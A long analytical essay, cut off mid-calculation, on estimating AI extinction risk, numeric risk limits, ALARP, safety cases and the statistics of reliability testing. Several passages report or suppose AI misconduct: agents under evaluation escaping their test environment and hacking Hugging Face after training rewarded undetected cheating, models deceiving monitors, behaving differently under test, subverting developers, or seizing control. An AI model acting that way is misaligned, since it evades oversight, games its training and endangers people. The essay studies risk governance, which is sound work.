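These are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out the constants. With the constants included, F's advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. Using those and the exact variances, the answers are about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score, so the estimates are, if anything, too low on the argument's own assumptions.

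The figure of a hundred million events depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events, which means G might outscore F just by getting easier questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1 per cent, and most of the luck cancels. The formulas that Serafini and colleagues give for comparing two earthquake forecasts then lead to about 100,000 events under either score. That is a thousand times fewer, but still more questions than a person could answer carefully.

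Of those 100,000 events, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1 per cent, and only about five of them happen. Nearly all the evidence against G comes from these 1,000, and five occurrences are few enough for luck to matter. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values, such as large losses on the stock market. In a comparison of two forecasters, the effective sample size is the number of extreme outcomes, however many ordinary days there are between them.

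Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a good record doesn't help to choose between a forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1 per cent and one who puts it at one in a million. The first could be slightly better on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare risks ten-thousandfold. This is right about ordinary track records, but their claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises this kind of error is too strong. If both forecasters answered 300 questions about independent events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. If the 1 per cent forecaster were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that. A few hundred comparable rare events would therefore expose the exaggeration, so the scoring argument applies to AI extinction only because it has no such reference class.

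People who run forecasting tournaments concede much of this. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that their research on "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, was meant to help intelligence analysts, never to assess extreme risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

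### Do the estimates lean high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, so they are more likely than others to believe it could end the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasting enthusiasts also belong to communities that worry about extinction. Such a bias would show up in election forecasts after a few votes, but nobody can check for it in forecasts of extinction.

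All of this is plausible, but there are also reasons to expect estimates to be too low. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, and executives who publish estimates have a reason to understate the risk because they sell the product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they leave this aside because people use high estimates, not low ones, to justify restrictions.

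A weaker argument for this view concerns incentives. The argument is that because the logarithmic score punishes low forecasts so heavily when the event happens, a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report something near the top of it. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But the score doesn't make this forecaster exaggerate, because 0.5 per cent is also the correct overall probability given those beliefs, and it's the figure that determines expected deaths.

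### Explaining a number to the people it burdens

The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a policymaker who restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, which requires an explanation from the forecaster. They appeal to the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Such a ban would heavily burden companies and researchers, and a forecaster's hunch that the risk is 3 per cent wouldn't give them a reason to accept it.

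Critics who see the numbers as false precision don't mind when companies use forecasts of AI risk privately, since a company that limits its own behaviour doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. They also object less to forecasts of AI's economic effects, where the stakes are lower and forecasters can build up a record.

The principle can also support restrictions. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject, and a government that allows the release relies on a contested belief that the risk is acceptable. Liberal states routinely stop people from endangering others. But people disagree about whether AI developers do endanger others, so the principle can't settle the question.

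Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that officials misread the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the level they would call optimistic. The example illustrates the problem well, but it also puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015 per cent, a figure they do not derive.

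### Numbers that no evidence could correct

The charge of false precision became more common in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent made headlines. The political scientist who writes the newsletter Hegemon said people were treating these percentages like lottery odds, which creates an "illusion of precision", though he did not object to numbers that everyone understands as subjective confidence. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the low figures from superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a comparison she would have no grounds for if we were completely clueless.

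Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, self-described long-standing sceptics of environmental claims that technology leads to catastrophe, examine the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. Their example is a 2025 study in which RAND researchers ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause human extinction, because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. The researchers left open the possibility that AI could secretly produce very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The Breakthrough writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. A probability built on these assumptions would change a lot with the answer, and giving it to several decimal places would hide this.

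The same writers think extinction is the wrong standard. They would rather see attention go to harms that resemble older risks, such as a nuclear war that AI helped to start, which could kill hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. A limit on such harms would be easier to enforce because there are more precedents for them.

The Cosmos Institute essayist argues that observation can't correct an estimate of P(doom). In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. But if someone puts the chance of AI extinction at 30 per cent and it doesn't happen, they can reply that they gave survival a 70 per cent chance.

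No single forecast between 0 and 100 per cent can fail that test, including a forecast of rain. We judge weather forecasters on many forecasts, and the essayist accepts this for superforecasters too. The important difference is again that there are no similar forecasts to judge P(doom) alongside. *Dark Speculation* makes a deeper version of the charge, arguing that nobody can even list the possible events, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. But "everyone dies" is a clear event even if nobody can list all the ways it could happen. Without that list, its probability is hard to estimate, but the meaning of a limit on that probability is still clear.

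Defenders of forecasting reply that P(doom) is connected to forecasts that can be checked against events. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. The first gives a 1 per cent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second gives the attack an 80 per cent chance, and would raise their estimate only to 10.2 per cent. Whether the attack happens will be evidence of which person understands cyberattacks better.

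Stating numbers also exposes a mistake. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would carry a one in a thousand chance of extinction, the chance of extinction is at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the first person's stated figure, so at least one of their three numbers must be wrong. They could not have found this out if they had only said that extinction was "very unlikely". The check doesn't show which number to change, and a person can pass it with wildly wrong beliefs. But stating numbers has this benefit even when the numbers are inaccurate.

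A number can also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Vague words would have hidden that rise. But the forecasters could draw on many past invasions, including an earlier Russian invasion of Ukraine, so their success gives little reason to trust a crowd's estimate of human extinction from AI.

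Harford raises the more practical doubt that even an accurate forecast may not help. He recounts how planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10 per cent would be in a similar position, because it couldn't work out from that figure which systems to restrict or what safeguards to demand.

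### Ignorance is not evidence of safety

We can't know that the risk is low if nobody can estimate it. Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities, thinks people who dismiss P(doom) confuse what we can know with what can happen: "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us."

Some sceptics do make estimates in words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that any guess at P(doom) is a wild one, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor similarly tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because restrictions "are likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction). They may have good qualitative reasons for this, but the people who favour restrictions have qualitative reasons too. If the evidence can't support a probability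 of extinction, it can hardly support confidence about which policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. To test those policies fairly, one would also have to consider whether they are good enough if the risk is high.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) suggests a way to report ignorance openly. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But your evidence directly supports a chance of only one in six, which Lohn calls the Belief. It rules out only the two blank sides, so the chance could be as high as four in six, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

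A 25 per cent estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI can rest on very different evidence. It could reflect 25 per cent Belief that extinction will happen, 75 per cent Belief that it won't, and no ignorance. It could also reflect 0.1 per cent Belief that it will happen, 0.3 per cent Belief that it won't, and 99.6 per cent ignorance. Both give odds of one to three, but the Plausibility of extinction is 25 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second.

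The choice between Belief and Plausibility matters for any numeric target. If nobody has studied a new system, there may be no evidence for or against a catastrophe, so the Belief is zero and the Plausibility is 100 per cent. A regulator who applied a one-in-a-million limit to Belief would approve the system because nobody had studied it, while one who applied it to Plausibility would refuse until the developer had gathered strong evidence of safety. A regulator who wants developers to prove that their systems are safe should therefore use Plausibility, though the developer would have to remove almost all ignorance to pass.

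### Does the argument reach targets?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about estimates, and a government can set a target without an estimate. Russell justified his limit of one in 100 million on the grounds that people already live with about that much risk from asteroids and similar hazards. Asteroid risk is the one extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can calculate. Their argument is therefore no reason to call his limit false precision.

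But to apply the limit, someone has to compare a particular system's risk with it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no developer can show that its system passes, because past cases, theory and judgement all fail to justify an estimate of the risk. Nor could any track record establish that the developer's assessor can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1 per cent risk. The target would then stop every system. Russell accepts that outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call it a burdensome restriction that needs a justification.

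The justification for the target can't be that every inventor must prove an extinction risk below one in 100 million. A company that makes spreadsheets has no validated model of extinction either, and nobody would ban spreadsheets. Applying the target to AI but not to spreadsheets requires a judgement that AI is much more dangerous. So the target still depends on a rough view of the risk, though a far cruder one than "10 per cent".

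Observable behaviour could support that judgement without a P(doom) estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Breakthrough writers don't think the agents acted of their own volition. They blame impossible tasks, safeguards that OpenAI had switched off, and training that rewarded undetected cheating. But they agree the incident is a reason for concern, and people can investigate and argue about it in a way they can't with a hunch. A government could make a political decision about whether the incident justifies treating AI differently from other software, and explain that decision to the people it restricts.

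The argument is a stronger objection to another use of the numbers, which is deciding how to divide safety spending among risks. Koessler and colleagues hoped that estimates would help companies do this consistently, which requires only that the estimates all be wrong by about the same factor. If one team overestimates the risk of hacking a hundredfold and another underestimates the risk of biological weapons a hundredfold, the company will spend too much on the first and too little on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal either mistake.

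Critics of P(doom) mostly accept numeric limits on things that people can count. The Cosmos Institute essay calls for institutions to set thresholds for observable harms, fund several approaches at once and insist on milestones before committing more. A regulator could, for example, limit how often a system takes forbidden actions in testing and check compliance directly. The Hegemon piece adds that alignment, like civilian control of an army, needs constant maintenance, so a single check before release wouldn't be enough. But a system can stay within all such limits until its first serious failure. Connecting the limits to extinction would take a theory of how small failures lead to large ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

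## The view that numbers should inform decisions without settling them

Koessler and colleagues agree with the critics that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, but they still want companies to write down a numeric limit, mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds. Capability thresholds are better triggers for everyday decisions because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the chance that it leads to a disaster. The numeric limit gives the company a reason for setting the threshold at a particular level.

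Developers can measure the computing power used in training even more easily. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. But computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

### From a risk limit to a safeguard

Koessler and colleagues describe the route from a limit to a safeguard in general terms, with biological weapons as their example. With invented figures, it could go like this:

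1. The company sets a risk limit. Releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than one in 10,000.
2. It builds a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI system to the harm. Suppose untrained people attempt an attack once every two years on average. Unaided, they have a 2 per cent chance of getting through the hardest stage and a 1 per cent chance of getting through all the others. The yearly chance of a successful attack without AI is then about 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.
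3. It works out what ability would break the limit. If the AI helps only with the hardest stage and raises success there to *s*, the yearly chance of an attack rises by 0.5 × 0.01 × (*s* − 0.02). This equals one in 10,000 when *s* is 4 per cent. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double untrained people's success at that stage, and the company can look for it in a trial with a harmless substitute task.
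4. It chooses safeguards for models above the threshold. If people in the trial succeed 12 per cent of the time with the model's help, the yearly chance of an attack would rise by one in 2,000, five times the limit. The safeguards would have to keep at least 80 per cent of attackers from getting that help.

The answer depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks, which no test of the model can reveal.

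| Attempts by untrained people | Success rate at the hardest stage that reaches the limit | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop if the model raises success to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 22% | None |
| One every two years | 4% | 80% |
| Five a year | 2.2% | 98% |

Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors while companies know what their models can do, so neither can complete the calculation alone. The trial would also be difficult, because at the usual statistical standards the company would need about 1,100 people in each group to tell a 4 per cent success rate from 2 per cent, and about 80,000 in each to tell 2.2 per cent from 2 per cent.

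Koessler and colleagues therefore want the calculation to influence the threshold without determining it. A company might keep a threshold that it finds allows more risk than its limit, because the ability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. It should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several safeguards so that no single failure is fatal.

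The calculation is still useful because it gives people something specific to disagree about. Someone who thinks 4 per cent is too strict has to name the input that is wrong. The calculation also accounts for likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how probable that was, and warned that this can make thresholds too strict. In the top row of the table, a model that makes attackers six times as likely to get through the hardest stage stays within the limit without any safeguards, because so few people try. Thresholds can also be too lenient, since a risk model that leaves out some routes to harm will underestimate the total.

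A company that sets separate risk limits for several hazards has to add them up to know the total risk it accepts. US rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the old total of 90. An AI company that allowed a one-in-10,000 increase in risk from each of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would be accepting an increase of about three in 10,000 overall.

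### Two limits and the band between them

Using two limits instead of one makes an exact estimate less important. The British nuclear limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death are one in 10,000 and one in a million. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

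Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is inside the band. A new safety system would halve that risk for the plant's remaining 40 years, preventing 1,000 × 0.000005 × 40 = 0.2 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator takes that to mean more than ten times the benefit, the operator has to install the system unless it costs more than £4 million.

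The band for nuclear plants is a hundredfold wide, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will usually still put a plant inside it. The operator has to keep looking for improvements either way. Such a band helps less with AI, because estimates of extinction risk range from far below one in a million to more than one in ten, and a band wide enough to cover that range would hardly constrain anyone.

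ALARP is also extremely demanding when the harm is extinction. A measure that removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would prevent 8,000 deaths on average in a population of eight billion. At £2 million per death, that is worth £16 billion, and with the same factor of ten a developer could refuse the measure only if it cost more than £160 billion. Few safeguards cost that much money, but Koessler and colleagues also count time as a cost, and a long delay to a useful technology could cost more than that.

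Critics of ALARP complain that it is vague and makes companies too cautious. The vagueness would be worse for AI, because nobody knows how much a particular safeguard reduces the chance of extinction. Still, an inspector can ask a developer what else it could have done and why it didn't, and can judge the answer without an accurate estimate of total risk.

### What experts agree on

Experts on AI policy seem to favour using several kinds of threshold together. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network that advises the OECD, and the rest were AI researchers outside it.

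Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should have different jobs, such as picking out systems for closer scrutiny or deciding whether a company may release one. They thought thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments, justified, future-proof and able to account for uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, easy to communicate and internationally harmonised, but none of these is on their list of qualities participants generally agreed on. This suggests the experts cared more about whether somebody could check a threshold than about whether it was numeric, though it doesn't mean they opposed numbers.

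Probabilities do badly on that criterion. Participants agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when a company has exceeded a risk limit. They also thought companies might, deliberately or not, underestimate risks to stay below the limit.

The survey is weaker support for the middle position than it may seem. Jonas Schuett, its first author, also co-wrote the paper with Koessler, and some of the survey's statements repeat that paper's recommendations, such as using risk limits to help set capability thresholds rather than as a strict rule. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, so the questions may have implied that they are, though some participants still doubted this.

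### What companies do

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A system is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High system. For a Critical system, it must also have them during development.

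OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules, defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This is only half of a numeric target, because it specifies the size of the harm but not the probability. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and considers them when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But its account of that decision doesn't state what probability would be too high. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

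When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has treated the model as having reached it. It also treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. This is similar in effect to limiting what Lohn calls Plausibility, since uncertainty counts against the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI's framework follows, allows companies to work this way. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what models can do, make the tiers measurable and leave a safety margin. They may add risk estimates but don't have to. Independent graders of company safety frameworks scored every company they rated below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance.

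### Safety cases

In 2026 OpenAI began to describe its goal as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The July attack on Hugging Face had shown that OpenAI's agents could escape an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

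OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards (such as isolation and monitoring), incident investigations, and safety case reviews. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk independently. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority safety alert within a set time, training stops automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

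Neither The Indian Express nor 卜 reports a maximum probability of catastrophe among these requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which gives the company's account of its own decisions in November, also describes its standard in words. At each stage, from training to public release, the company asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", without attaching a probability to "sufficient". Its Safety Advisory Group may review the answer, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

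OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that others can prevent harm if one fails. During training it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, and during deployment it depends more on alignment. The layers provide less protection if they can fail for the same reasons. If three layers each have a one-in-100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that something defeats all three at once, such as a model that can deceive its monitors and break out of its environment, the combined risk is about one in 1,000. A company could call its protections "sufficient" at either level of risk, but if it had to give a number, it would have to decide which level it meant.

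Safety cases therefore still require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety Cases*, the argument should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has said that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, specify its main claim or quantify confidence in its arguments.

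### What stops "acceptable" from shifting

A company under competitive pressure can relax a standard expressed only in words. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

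A numeric limit wouldn't have prevented this, because a company that can rewrite its promises can also rewrite its numbers. People also noticed the change without one, since Anthropic made it openly and journalists reported it. A number would do more to expose a company that changed its standard without changing the text. A reader can't tell whether "sufficient" safeguards in November 2026 are stricter or looser than "sufficient" safeguards a year earlier, but can see that a company has gone from accepting a risk of one in 10,000 to accepting one in 1,000.

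Competition can also weaken a numeric limit without anyone changing the number. Suppose two companies each promise not to raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Each expects the other to release a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and calculates that its own similar system would add only 0.1 points because most of the danger would exist anyway. Both stay within their limits, but the world faces a risk of more than 1 per cent, which neither company would have allowed itself to create alone. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

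OpenAI's rules use both a moving baseline and a fixed one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI would have to judge that condition itself, while it had a commercial reason to think the condition was met. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons instead compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release in 2026 can't change that comparison, so this threshold is less vulnerable to competitive pressure than a limit on added risk, although it contains no probability.

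People who prefer qualitative arguments can also reply that reviewers can't inspect an invented figure the way they can inspect an argument. If a company claims that its isolated environment will hold, a reviewer can try to break out of it. But if the company reports a one-in-100,000 chance of escape by averaging guesses from a staff meeting, the reviewer has nothing to test. This is a good reason to reject numbers presented without their workings, but it has less force when the workings are shown, as in the biological weapons calculation. A company could halve its estimate there by assuming half as many attacks, but the assumption would be written down, and a government with better intelligence could challenge it.

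Inspection of qualitative claims has started. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Its researchers will get training data, monitoring records and unreleased models, so they can find evidence against such claims without estimating a probability. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not just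 because a finding is unfavourable.

If Apollo finds no subversion in four months, OpenAI still won't know whether the remaining risk is 1 per cent or one in a million. It will have to decide whether it knows enough to proceed, while its competitors make the same decision.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that these standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI cited its September pause in training as a safety decision it made despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether others followed comparable standards.

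OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds on perplexity rather than on a probability of harm. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and lower scores are better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A shared perplexity limit would have the same weakness as a shared limit on risk, because each company would report its own compliance. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards and what governments would do. Most participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey thought that neither companies nor governments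 should set the thresholds alone.

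## How small a failure probability evidence can support

A clean result from Apollo's four-month examination would be evidence of a low risk, but how low depends mainly on how many tests Apollo runs.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the largest value they can't reject satisfies

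(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 per cent. To lower this bound to one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

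A system must be much safer than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure probability is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trials without failing. For a 95 per cent chance, its true failure probability must be about one in 58 million.

Running three million trials is practical for AI if each trial is short. At a minute per trial, 1,000 copies of a model would finish in 50 hours. So testing can, in principle, support a target of one in a million per answer. It can't support the same target for a whole population of copies, because to show that a million copies have less than a one-in-a-million chance of any failure in a year, the developer would have to run all of them for three million years without a failure.

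Nobody can run trials of extinction itself, and testers who count smaller failures still lack a theory that connects them to catastrophe.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers ran into this limit when aircraft began to depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence in a program they could gain from watching it run without failing. According to their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they were reacting to requirements that some safety-critical systems should fail less than once in a billion hours.

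They used a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a person's prior beliefs about the failure rate and revises them in the light of the tests. If someone starts with no idea of the rate and sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. Only very strong prior knowledge shortens the wait. For example, a tester who wants an even chance that the program will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, has to believe before testing that it will last a million.

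In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion without using prior beliefs. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

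Engineers normally fix the faults they find, but reaching the required reliability this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once testers removed 23 bugs, but they would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. For the other five programs, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

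Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In a military command system they analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

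Systems that rarely have to act are an exception, because testers can simulate their inputs much faster than they arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, they could check the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its testing this way. They could do so for an AI system that made one grave decision a month, if they could simulate those decisions realistically. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

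For most software, the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest", according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. One standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers lacked confidence in the results.

Littlewood and Strigini thought the billion-hour requirement was reasonable because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it allows about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and the system is probably one of many on each aircraft. But they objected that nobody could know whether a system met the requirement until it had been in use for a very long time.

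### Why the rule fails for AI

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that test conditions match real ones. AI developers will find all three hard to satisfy.

Trials are not independent if they repeat the same situation. Suppose a developer collects three million clean results by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each. If the model responds to a given prompt in much the same way every time, the developer has tested only about 1,000 situations. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 0.3 per cent, 3,000 times higher than if all three million trials were independent.

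AI developers also change their systems often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage at which the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. A developer that updates a model every month never has more than a month of evidence about any one version. A model that keeps learning while people use it changes even between updates.

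The most serious problem is that AI systems meet situations that the tests left out. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. People put AI systems to new uses all the time, and a model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a fraction *q* of the situations a system meets are of a kind that never appeared in testing. The tests don't limit how often the system fails in those, so the overall bound is

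(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

If *q* is one in 1,000, the bound on the failure probability stays at about one in 1,000 even after a trillion trials without a failure. A superhuman system's first real opportunity to seize control would be one of these situations, because testers can't safely stage it.

The system probably won't fail in every new situation. But to claim a bound below *q*, the developer has to argue that the system's good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations the tests didn't cover, and that argument could be wrong.

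### The chance that the argument is wrong

Reasoning has a limit of its own, which three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described in 2008. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The total risk is

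P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a developer's safety case claims a one-in-a-million risk. Reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. The total is

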